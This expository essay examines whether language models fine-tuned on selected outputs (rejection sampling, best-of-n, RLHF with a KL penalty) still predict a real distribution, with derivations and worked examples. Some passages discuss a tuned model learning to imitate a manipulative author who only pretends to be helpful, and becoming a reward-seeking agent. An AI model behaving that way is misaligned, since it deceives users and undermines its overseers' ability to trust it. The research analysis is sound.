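# Whether a language model fine-tuned on selected outputs still predicts any real distribution

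## Training on selected outputs, and what "predicting a real distribution" could mean

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. First they train a neural network on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, to predict each token from the ones before it, which produces a base model. Then they train the base model further on outputs that a human rater, a learned scoring model or an automatic checker has approved, so that it follows instructions or solves problems more often. Here, "selection training" means any form of this second stage.

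A base model's probabilities can be interpreted simply as estimates of what some author would write next. Selection training puts that interpretation in doubt, because the developer is now training the model on outputs somebody approved rather than on what people wrote. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) observe in *Know When You're Wrong* that nearly all modern models finish with reinforcement learning, which is one form of selection training, so the doubt applies to almost every model in ordinary use.

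Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that it matters in practice whether a tuned model is still a predictor. If it is, and now predicts text under some added condition, a developer can look for a safe condition and choose the reward to obtain it. If the model has become an agent that optimises for reward, changing the condition offers no such assurance. They think it is very hard to tell which kind of model a given training run has produced.

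### Log loss and KL divergence

Training on ordinary text uses log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose that after some opening phrase, 70% of authors continue with "tea" and 30% with "coffee". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, the lowest possible. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76 nats, because it does slightly better when the next word is "tea" but much worse when it is "coffee".

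Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, state the general rule. For texts drawn from a source D and a model M,

expected log loss = H(D) + KL(D‖M).

H(D) is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that no model can reduce. KL(D‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(D(x)/M(x)) over texts x drawn from D. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. In the example, it is the 0.15 nats by which the 0.9/0.1 model's loss exceeds H(D). The lowest possible loss is therefore H(D), which a model reaches only if its probabilities equal those of the source. This is the mathematical reason for calling a base model a predictor, although a real network trained on a finite corpus only comes near the optimum.

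The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence can change which model counts as closer to the source. Suppose a source gives answers A and B equally often, one model always answers A, and another answers A, B and a wrong answer C a third of the time each. KL(source‖model) is infinite for the first model, because it gives B no probability, and 0.41 for the second. KL(model‖source) is 0.69 for the first model and infinite for the second, because the source never gives C.

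Both divergences are zero when a network matches its source exactly, but a network that cannot do so learns a different distribution depending on which order its training minimises. Next-token training puts the source first. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as mass-covering, meaning that the model has to keep some probability on everything that occurs in its data and may also put some on things that do not. Training that puts the model first is mode-seeking, so the model tends to keep some of the source's answers and drop the rest.

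### The forms of selection training

In the simplest form, the developer samples outputs from a model, has them scored, and fine-tunes on the best ones with ordinary log loss. OpenAI used this method, which it called FeedME, to train text-davinci-002. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria and used a weighted sum of 89 of them as the reward. They then fine-tuned three open models on the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt. In one experiment, they changed only the weights on liberal and conservative argument, keeping the same prompts and candidate answers. The resulting change in which answers were selected shifted the tuned models' political lean in line with the weights, including on topics that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

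When a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that must pass tests, developers use rejection sampling. They draw several answers to each problem, discard those that fail, and fine-tune on the rest. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that the remaining answers are exact samples from the base model restricted to passing answers, so the relative probabilities of correct answers don't change. But if the developer draws a fixed number of answers per problem and pools those that pass, each problem's share of the training data is proportional to how often the base model solves it, and problems it never solves are left out.

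Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns only the one with the highest score, which takes more compute than drawing one. Best-of-n distillation trains the model so that a single draw resembles the winner of n. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that the obvious method, training on the winners with log loss, is valid in theory but needed a lot of data and improved only marginally on the starting model. *BOND* (2024) instead minimises a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL divergence.

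In reinforcement learning the model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the update raises the probability of outputs that score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave an early version for language models. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text; from these choices they fitted a reward model r; then they tuned a model π, which began as a copy of the language model ρ, to obtain a high value of

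r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

Averaged over the outputs of π, the subtracted term is the KL penalty, β·KL(π‖ρ), and β sets its strength. The penalty kept the outputs varied and kept π within the range where the reward model was reliable. In the style tasks, it also preserved coherence and topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. For today's reasoning models, a checker often replaces the human rater, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this the dominant way of training them.

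These methods have much in common. Dai and Du show that maximising reward under a KL penalty is the same as minimising KL(tuned model‖target), where the target is the base model reweighted towards high reward. With a pass/fail checker, as β approaches zero, that target becomes the distribution that rejection sampling draws its training data from. Fine-tuning on accepted answers instead minimises KL(target‖tuned model), so an imperfect network tends to keep the various kinds of success and let some failures in. With reinforcement learning, an imperfect network tends to avoid failures but may lose some kinds of success.

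Xie and colleagues argue that pre-training and ordinary supervised fine-tuning match a data distribution, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns reward, however rare it was in the data. This is correct about the original data, but the tuned model could still match another distribution, most obviously the reweighted target.

### Three things a tuned model might predict

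Saying that a fine-tuned model "still predicts a real distribution" can mean at least three things: its probabilities match what some group of people would write, what the base model would generate and the filter would pass, or whatever the training pipeline happened to produce.

The claim about people is the most ambitious, since it requires a population, real or at least imaginable, whose writing has the frequencies that the model gives. *Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, sketches one way this could hold. Pre-training minimises KL(human‖model), which makes the model assign high probability to what people write but does not guarantee that people would write everything the model produces. If human approval measures how probable an output is among human writers, then training on approval minimises the opposite divergence, KL(model‖human), and still pushes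 the model toward human text. That condition is doubtful, because a rater can approve of an answer that is more thorough, patient or polished than anyone would have written, and can dislike things that people write all the time.

The claim about filtered drafts doesn't depend on whether anyone writes like them. A base model and an acceptance rule, which sets the chance of keeping each output, are enough to define the distribution of drafts that pass mathematically. That distribution matches the writing of some group of people only if the base model is accurate about people and the rule happens to select texts as that group would write them.

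Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct solutions can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on where the solutions come from. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, on school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Training on the dataset's own solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.09%, while training on correct solutions drafted by the model itself raised it to 94.62%. The dataset's correct solutions and the model's correct solutions are different distributions, so anyone who claims that a tuned model predicts correct solutions has to specify which distribution they mean. The result comes from one small model and one dataset, and it does not show which distribution a tuned model ends up matching.

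The claim about the pipeline is almost uninformative, because the identity that Mazor and colleagues state holds for any source D. For example, D could be the output of a pipeline that keeps only drafts with a prime number of letters. A network trained to convergence on those drafts with log loss, given enough capacity and data, will match the probabilities of that source, and so it "predicts" prime-lettered drafts. The same reasoning applies to a pipeline that keeps texts by coin toss, or one that keeps only lies. Because the description fits every possible outcome of training, it can't help us decide whether a particular outcome is a predictor in any interesting sense.

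This claim is harder to defend for reinforcement learning, because the training samples come from the model itself as it changes, and there is no fixed dataset to converge on. Every sampler predicts its own outputs, since the divergence of any distribution from itself is zero, so this doesn't distinguish the finished model from any other.

The pipeline claim still has two small problems. A training run may stop well short of convergence, as the weak results of plain best-of-n fine-tuning suggest. The claim also doesn't cover prompts unlike those in training, because the pipeline produced no data for those prompts. On them, the model's behavior depends heavily on whether it has learned something about writers, about a filter, or about how to score well.

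### The "camera" test

Hubinger and colleagues frame the question more strictly than the pipeline claim does, without requiring that a human wrote every text. They begin with a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and co-authors, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show of a diamond in a vault. The model predicts the footage, which may look the same whether the diamond is still there or a thief has stolen it and put a screen in front of the lens.

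People write things, some of the writing gets onto the internet, and a developer scrapes part of it, filters it and splits it into tokens to make a language model's training data. The camera, in their usage, is this whole process from the state of the world to a distribution of data. A good predictor has to model both the world and the camera. Filtering alone therefore doesn't rule out that a model predicts a real distribution, since every base model's corpus has been through some.

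A fine-tuning set passes the test if some way of observing the world would have yielded its data. Documents from a website that the original corpus missed clearly pass. Public forum answers with more than a hundred votes seem to pass too, because anyone can see the votes on the forum. Hubinger and colleagues see trouble when the data depends on the model, as its own outputs do, or when somebody selected the data by a criterion other than how well it represents the world, so that no clear camera corresponds to its collection. Their main example is FeedME-style training on high-reward samples, which they expect to be essentially the same as applying reinforcement learning directly.

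Taken literally, the test is too easy to pass. Raters, reward models and servers full of drafts are part of the world too, so a camera pointed at the developer's own pipeline would record exactly the fine-tuning set. Every dataset would then have a camera, and the test would reduce to the pipeline claim. The word "clear" must therefore exclude some cameras, and a distinction that Hubinger and colleagues draw elsewhere in the paper helps to show which. They separate a predictor with a fixed, physical camera, for instance "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", from a general inductor, whose hypotheses include every computable procedure that might have generated its data. For a general inductor, the developer's pipeline is as good a hypothesis as any. A test that can fail needs a fixed camera, one that somebody could describe without mentioning the model being trained or the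 score it receives.

Selected outputs meet that standard to different degrees. Correct solutions to school arithmetic nearly meet it, because answer keys and worked examples exist, even if a model's drafts differ from them in style. For texts selected by a weighted sum of 89 rubric scores, it is much harder to name a website, profession or period in which such texts would appear as often as they do in the fine-tuning set.

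There are three competing views of what a model becomes when it is fine-tuned on selected outputs. The first is that it still predicts text, but only text that would pass the filter. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. The second is that selection turns the model into a policy, a rule for choosing outputs by their results, which need not correspond to any population of authors. The third is that the answer depends on the kind of selection, because some filters and rewards leave a predictor without goals of its own and others do not.

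## The view that the tuned model predicts the texts that pass the filter

On this view, the tuned model estimates how a text would continue if the base model had drafted it and a filter had accepted the draft. The best argument for this view is that the optimal distribution under the training objective is mathematically identical to a distribution of accepted drafts, both for fine-tuning on accepted drafts and for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

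### Fine-tuning on accepted drafts

Suppose a base model drafts an answer y to a prompt x with probability p(y|x), and an editor keeps the draft with probability a(x,y), the acceptance rule. The chance that the base model drafts y and the editor keeps it is p(y|x)·a(x,y). Adding this up over all possible answers gives Z(x), the acceptance rate, which is the chance that the editor keeps a draft at all. Among the kept drafts, y therefore has the frequency

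q(y|x) = p(y|x)·a(x,y)/Z(x).

This filtered distribution, q(y|x), follows from Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the editor's acceptance as the evidence. It is the base model's probability for y given that the editor accepted it. On average, the base model generates 1/Z(x) drafts for each one the editor keeps.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model M on the kept drafts with ordinary log loss. The data come from q, so the avoidable part of the loss is KL(q‖M), which is zero only when M equals q. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, reach the same result through the gradients, showing that for a pass/fail checker, each step of fine-tuning on accepted samples lowers KL(q‖M) on average. They add that in practice the pool of accepted drafts is finite, and the network can overfit it.

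Because a language model produces one token at a time, matching q requires its probability for each token to equal the base model's probability multiplied by the chance that a draft continuing with that token will pass, then rescaled. Suppose the base model starts a problem with method 1 in 80% of drafts and method 2 in 20%, and that method 1 gives a correct answer 10% of the time and method 2 does so 90% of the time. If the filter keeps only correct answers, 8 of every 100 drafts pass with method 1 and 18 pass with method 2. A model that only predicts passing drafts will therefore start with method 2 about 69% of the time. This can look like a preference for the better method, but prediction alone produces it, so better performance after tuning is not evidence against this view.

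Developers often sample from the tuned model, filter again and tune again. With a pass/fail filter, further rounds don't change the ideal result, because every draft already passes. With a graded rule, each round multiplies a draft's weight by a(x,y) again. After ten rounds, the probability of a draft that the editor keeps half the time has fallen by a factor of 1,024 relative to that of a draft the editor always keeps.

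The ideal result is less definite if the developer updates the model after every small batch. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyses a procedure that samples from the current model until it has a set number of correct answers, makes one update on them, and starts again. This procedure optimises the logarithm of the model's probability of answering correctly. Any model that gives only correct answers maximises this objective, whichever correct answers it gives, so the filtered base model is no longer the only ideal result.

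### Reinforcement learning as an editor

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks quite different, because the developer scores outputs and never discards any. For one prompt, the aim is to find the model π that maximises

J(π) = (average of r under π) − β·KL(π‖p).

To prove that the optimum is the reweighted target that Dai and Du describe, write that target as

q_β(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z_β,

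where Z_β is the sum of p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Taking logarithms gives r = β·log(q_β/p) + β·log Z_β. Substituting this for r in the objective and writing out the KL penalty as the average of β·log(π/p), the terms in log p cancel and leave

J(π) = β·log Z_β − β·KL(π‖q_β).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q_β, so q_β is the only optimum.

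The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory, where Todorov and Kappen published versions in the 2000s, and notes that physicists call the same form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with Lagrange multipliers and describes the optimum as the base policy preserved but tilted by the reward.

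To see that q_β is a filtered distribution, let r_max be the highest reward that any output can get, and suppose the editor keeps each draft with probability

a(y) = exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).

The exponent is never above zero, so this is a valid probability. In the filtering formula, the factor exp(−r_max/β) appears in both the numerator and the acceptance rate, so it cancels, leaving p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z_β. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is thus the distribution of drafts kept by an editor who always keeps those with the highest reward and keeps others less often as their reward decreases.

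The proof needs the reward to have an upper bound, which it does when the model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many outputs. The editor doesn't need to know r_max exactly, since using a higher number gives the same distribution and only makes the editor reject more drafts. But some filter fits almost any policy, so the equivalence is informative only when we can specify the filter independently of the model it is supposed to explain.

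Developers can also run this editor as an algorithm. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) samples from the optimum by accepting or rejecting a fine-tuned model's drafts in this way. The editor keeps every draft when β is very large and only the highest-reward drafts as β approaches zero, so the paper recommends a small β only when the reward model is accurate and robust. *Q-Probe* (2024) draws k drafts from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/β). It proves that the result approaches the same optimum as k grows.

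Best-of-n sampling works differently, although many papers call it rejection sampling, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Whether a draft is kept depends on the other drafts in its batch. If ties are rare, an editor can still reproduce the result almost exactly by keeping each draft y with probability F(y)^(n−1), where F(y) is the share of base-model drafts that score below y. This is the probability that the other n − 1 drafts in a batch all score lower than y. The editor accepts one draft in n.

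### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Draft | Base probability | Reward | Chance of keeping, β = 1 | Result, β = 1 | Chance of keeping, β = 0.25 | Result, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.389 | 0.018 | 0.084 |
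| C | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.912 |

At β = 1 the editor keeps about one draft in 4.2 (23.7%). A, the base model's most common answer, is still the most common among the kept drafts, but only narrowly. At β = 0.25 the editor keeps about one draft in 18, and nearly all of those are C. Each additional point of reward multiplies a draft's chance of being kept by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the share of drafts kept approaches one in 20, because C is one draft in 20.

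We can check the result at β = 1 by computing the objective, which is the average reward minus the penalty. The unchanged base model has an average reward of 0.35 and no penalty, for a total of 0.35. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3.00, for a total of −1.00. The editor's mixture has an average reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 0.56. No other mixture of the three answers has a higher total.

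In both cases the editor only changes the proportions of drafts that the base model could already write. If C had a base probability of zero, no reward could raise it. Kruszewski and colleagues similarly conclude that, in reasoning models, reinforcement learning with a checker amplifies behaviours already present in the base model and doesn't create fundamentally new capabilities. This is true in the exact mathematics but rules out little, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability.

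### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses the equivalence to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the ideal model puts all its probability on the text or texts with the highest reward. This "distribution collapse" would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text. With a penalty, the base model acts as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that searches the distributions a network can represent for one close to the posterior.

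This evidence can be read as the editor accepting the text, which happens with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The posterior is then the distribution over what the base model wrote, given that the editor accepted it. This is a prediction about a definite event, even if no such editor exists.

Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of their reading is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. For a chatbot that must never swear, the target is the base model's distribution with all texts containing swearing removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. A developer can sample from this target by discarding drafts that contain swearing whenever somebody uses the chatbot, or can train a network to approximate it. If the chatbot then behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

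They also argue that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without a penalty makes models degenerate, while generative distributional control, which matches a target without being reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF. This is a good argument for designing training around a target distribution, but weaker evidence that any particular network has reached its target, since a method can work well without reaching it.

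Proponents of the Bayesian account acknowledge that it doesn't yet explain some regularities. In one set of RLHF experiments, average reward grew roughly with the square root of the tuned model's KL divergence from its starting point, which the account doesn't predict. They also warn that the reward is only a proxy for what people want. In two studies they cite, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. A model could therefore match its posterior perfectly and still be predicting texts that score well on an unreliable measure of people's preferences.

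*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for agents, with a whole trajectory in place of a single text. The equivalence can fail when the agent acts in an unpredictable environment. Suppose an agent buys lottery tickets and the editor keeps only the episodes in which it wins. Every kept episode contains a winning ticket, but training cannot make the agent's tickets win more often, so no model can produce the filtered distribution of episodes, even though that distribution exists. The equivalence is exact when the model writes everything the reward depends on, as in a single answer to a question, or when the environment always responds to the same action in the same way.

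### Pass/fail rewards and their many optima

When a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, the editor keeps every passing draft and keeps each failing draft with probability exp(−1/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates the β needed for 90% of the tuned model's outputs to pass. If the base model passes half the time, β must be about 0.45, and the editor keeps one failing draft in nine. If it passes only 10% of the time, β must be about 0.23, and the editor keeps one failing draft in 81. The same β can therefore mean quite different amounts of filtering for different models or problems.

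As β approaches zero, the editor stops keeping failures and the optimum approaches the filtered distribution. Many developers remove the penalty, which sets β to exactly zero. The objective is then the probability of passing, so every model that gives only passing answers scores the maximum of 1.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass the filter. The filtered distribution gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and its average reward is 1. A model that always gives the first answer also averages 1, as does one that picks the second or third with equal probability. Infinitely many models do the same, and the reward gives no reason to prefer the filtered distribution to the others.

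Dymetman proves that, of all distributions that contain only passing answers, the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. In the example, its divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while that of a model that always gives the first answer is log 10, or 2.30 nats. With even a tiny KL penalty, the filtered distribution therefore scores higher than any other distribution in this group.

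Without a penalty, the result depends on how training proceeds. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that policy-gradient training, the usual method, tends to keep the model close to where it started. The model samples outputs to which it already gives high probability, and each update moves it to a nearby reweighted distribution. The paper argues that, among the perfectly scoring models the network can represent, this process converges on the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence. If real training did this, and the network could represent the filtered distribution, it would produce that distribution without a penalty.

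That conclusion depends on idealised updates. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score for each answer and probabilities computed from the scores in the standard way, plain gradient ascent raises the score of each passing answer in proportion to its current probability. In Dymetman's example, the answer with probability 0.22 would therefore become more likely relative to the answer with probability 0.18, whereas filtering would keep their ratio fixed. Dymetman also found that exact gradient training with a very small β concentrated a toy model's probability on a few answers (mode collapse), even when the model could represent the filtered distribution. With a pass/fail reward and no penalty, the objective alone doesn't imply that the model predicts passing drafts, so that view needs support from experiments.

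Kruszewski, Dymetman and colleagues conclude that developers should make the filtered distribution the explicit target of reasoning training. They think this target is sound and blame the loss of variety in models trained by reinforcement learning on the divergence that training minimises. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others.

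The starting model's proofs were correct 55.3% of the time, and it solved 86.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, run here without a KL penalty, raised the share of correct proofs to 70.0% but lowered the share of problems solved to 81.0%, a net loss of 11 problems. A version of the paper's own method that favours covering the whole filtered distribution got 62.0% of proofs correct and solved 88.5% of the problems, four more than the starting model. That gain is small, and the paper tested only one model on one task, but choosing a different divergence did avoid the loss. A model that matched the filtered distribution perfectly would solve, on its first attempt, every problem that the starting model can ever solve, so these models are still far from a perfect match.

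### Which condition the model has learned

Prompting is also a simple kind of filter, since it conditions the base model on texts that begin with the prompt. A prompt can only fix particular words, while a rater or a program can select for any property it can recognise. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues see this as the appeal of RLHF for steering a predictor, because it can impose indirect conditions of the form "we observe some text that satisfies the following criteria". The main practical limit is that texts meeting a condition may be too rare to sample. A program can check a password instantly, but a base model might generate text for centuries without producing the right one, so a developer couldn't train on that condition even though the formula defines it.

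The RLHF conditioning hypothesis holds that RLHF conditions the base model and doesn't produce an agent. A KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if Korbak and colleagues' theorem held in practice, but Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that it does. The theorem describes training that has converged, and it doesn't cover early stopping, which developers often use instead of an explicit penalty to limit a model's drift. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained with a penalty scored higher on the reward model than those stopped early at the same KL distance, but earned no more true reward. They guess that the two methods differ little in practice, but acknowledge that the experiments measured reward, whereas the hypothesis is about how the model generalises.

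They also doubt that every reward corresponds to a condition anyone can state. A reward of 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise clearly corresponds to one, but a reward based on how beautiful raters find the picture does not. The model might earn the same beauty reward by learning that the world is more beautiful than its training data suggested, by learning these particular raters' tastes, or by predicting pictures by somebody who wants their approval.

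The same problem arises with a reward for being helpful, which fits the condition "This is a very helpful AI" but also "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", or simply "The following text is helpful". Exact filtering wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose that 20% of a base model's drafts imitate a sincerely helpful author, 5% imitate a manipulative author who tries to appear helpful, and 75% imitate neither. If the raters accept 60% of the sincere drafts, 80% of the manipulative ones and 4% of the rest, then out of every 100 drafts they accept 12 sincere ones, 4 manipulative ones and 3 others. A tuned model that predicted the accepted drafts perfectly would imitate the manipulative author 21% of the time, up from 5% in the base model.

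Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing rewards that make the condition easier to interpret. A rater could estimate the probability P that an output has some property, and the developer could use log P as the reward. At β = 1 the editor's acceptance probability is then P itself, so the editor keeps a draft that the rater rates at 50% half the time. At β = 0.5 the acceptance probability is P², and the editor keeps the same draft only a quarter of the time. Where such estimates aren't available, the researchers recommend at least keeping the reward within fixed bounds, which limits how far training can shift the odds between any two drafts. With either measure, the developer still doesn't know what the model will do if the rater's estimates are wrong.

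Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which the hypothesis could fail altogether. Gradient descent might begin with a model that predicts a very helpful agent and then remove everything except the part that does the agent's optimising, because the narrower task no longer needs the rest. Or the condition might be so complicated that storing it in the network takes more space than storing a simple goal and the ability to work out what gets rewarded. With a prompt, the network doesn't have to store the condition, because the user supplies it each time.

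They think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the result of training depends strongly on the starting model, because they believe RLHF starts from a predictor. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the tuning, or penalising KL divergence, would then help preserve the model's general ability to predict. The formula for the optimum doesn't show whether this works, since a predictor of accepted drafts and an agent that seeks reward could give identical outputs on every training prompt.

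## The view that the tuned model chooses outputs and no longer predicts

People who hold this view start from what developers want a tuned model to do. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who had worked on OpenAI's early experiments with human feedback, commented on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples. He wrote that the model was meant to do what the user asked as well as it could, not to sample from possible worlds. Suppose users ask whether a claim is true, and the model's probability for the claim is 80%. The model OpenAI wanted would tell all of them "Probably", whereas a model that samples would tell four out of five "Yes" and the rest "No".

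Both models have the same information about the claim. The sampling model's information is in how often each answer appears, which no single user can see. The other model conveys it through the meaning of its answer, so the probability near 1 that it gives to "Probably" as the next word is not an estimate of whether the claim is true. Christiano thought people usually want the second behaviour. Users of base models already get more reasonable answers by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, but this causes its own odd failures. He also saw uses for the pure generative model and thought OpenAI should offer both.

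The example is a good reason to doubt that a tuned model matches what people write, but the model could still be predicting filtered drafts. Suppose the base model answers "Yes" 56% of the time, "No" 14% and "Probably" 30%. If raters keep every "Probably" and one in ten of the other answers, "Probably" makes up 81% of the kept answers. If they keep only one in a hundred of the others, its share rises to 98%. A strict enough filter therefore produces nearly the behaviour that Christiano described.

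Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, describes the contrast as one between steering and modelling. In his account, RLHF trains something like an agent whose world consists of text. It learns to prefer some courses that a text can take, and it picks words that steer the text onto them. He compares this with putting each text's human rating at its start, training the model to predict the next token as usual, and then prompting it with a high rating. That model learns how highly rated texts continue and reproduces the variety among them, whereas RLHF pushes the steering model to remove any variation that might lower its score. Developers can also prompt with a rating that is high but that people regularly achieve, which makes the model less likely to exploit the raters' mistakes. Steiner concedes that this kind of prediction is harder and that models tend to do worse at it.

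A critic objected that base-model training is also a way of making an agent, since it teaches the model to imitate the internet as if the internet were an expert choosing words. Both base and tuned models output a probability for every possible next token. Steiner replied that calling these numbers probabilities makes much more sense when training uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but a reward is not, since without a penalty it favours always giving the highest-scoring answer.

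Another participant in these discussions claimed that a fine-tuned model's token probabilities no longer represent probabilities, but instead measure how good a continuation is, in some opaque sense that may not match what the developers hoped to teach. Someone replied that developers know exactly what they optimised each model for, log loss in one case and reward in the other, but don't know what the network itself is optimising in either case. That is a fair warning about inferring a model's goals from its training. However, the claim about token probabilities can be checked mathematically for an ideally tuned model.

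### The look-ahead factor

As the example of the two solution methods showed, a model that matches the filtered distribution has to weight each token by the chance that a draft continuing with it will pass. Let V be the chance that the base model, continuing from the text so far, will produce something the filter accepts. Before the first token, V is the acceptance rate Z. After the last token, V is 1 if the filter accepts the finished text and 0 if it doesn't.

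In the filtered distribution, all the texts that begin with an opening s have a combined probability of p(s)·V(s)/Z. Dividing this quantity for s plus one more token by the same quantity for s gives

q(next token) = p(next token)·V(after)/V(before).

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this formula for systems that force a model's output to obey a grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language. It calls V the survival probability and identifies the formula as a Doob h-transform, which conditions a random process on a later event. The paper contrasts this with hard masking, a common shortcut that only blocks tokens that would make valid text impossible.

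Suppose a text can open with either "Since" or "Clearly", to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The filter passes 90% of the texts that begin with "Since" and 10% of those that begin with "Clearly". Before the first word, V is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. After selection, "Since" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9/0.18 = 0.5, and "Clearly" has 0.9 × 0.1/0.18 = 0.5. Hard masking would leave the probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9, because an acceptable text can begin with either word.

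The formula applies again at each later token. With a pass/fail filter, every accepted text becomes 5.6 times (1/0.18) as probable as it was under the base model. If the text opens with "Since", the first word contributes a factor of 5 and all the others together contribute only 1.1. If it opens with "Clearly", the first word contributes a factor of 0.56 and the rest contribute 10. After an opening that rarely leads to an accepted text, the tuned model's probabilities must therefore differ much more from the base model's to produce an acceptable ending.

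This example shows why a tuned model's probabilities don't measure goodness. The two words have equal probabilities after selection, although texts that begin with "Since" pass nine times as often. Only the ratio of the tuned probability to the base probability reflects this difference. It is 5 for "Since" and 0.56 for the other word. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. At the optimum, the change in value from one token to the next equals the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's, up to the factor β. Measuring goodness therefore requires both models, and the measurement is exact only if training has reached the optimum.

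Steiner had suggested something similar. He described the KL penalty as a budget that the agent uses to multiply the base model's probabilities by some factor. In his view, the logarithm of that factor, rather than the final probability, shows what the agent "wants" in each situation, while the base model supplies the dynamics of a world that the agent has only limited power to change. In the filtered distribution, his factor is V(after)/V(before).

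### One quantity with two readings

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards, which depends on the values of the states that can follow. V is a value function whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Its value before a token is the average of its values after each possible token, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

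*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses both readings. In its method, a model writes many partial texts in parallel, and a learned estimate of V determines which are copied and which are dropped. The paper shows that V is the expected future reward if the base model finishes the text, so learning it is an ordinary problem of evaluating a fixed policy. It also shows that V is the likelihood, given the text so far, of a later observation such as "a reader gave this review five stars". Researchers have trained estimates of V in both ways. Some train a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished one will have the desired property. Others use soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that makes the estimates at successive tokens consistent with one another.

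The connection also holds outside language models. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches an imaginary yes-or-no event to each step of an agent's path and sets the chance of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. He then asks what the agent probably did, given that every event came out "yes". The chance of "yes" at all the remaining steps corresponds to V, and reinforcement learning researchers call its logarithm a soft value function. It is "soft" because it averages over all actions, giving more weight to good ones, instead of counting only the best.

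With a KL penalty, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible endings replaces the acceptance probability. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) gives the optimum of RLHF in this form, with each token's probability proportional to its base probability times the exponentiated value of the text up to and including that token. In the example, if an accepted text earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the optimum opens with "Since" 19% of the time at β = 1 and 46% at β = 0.25, approaching 50% as β approaches zero.

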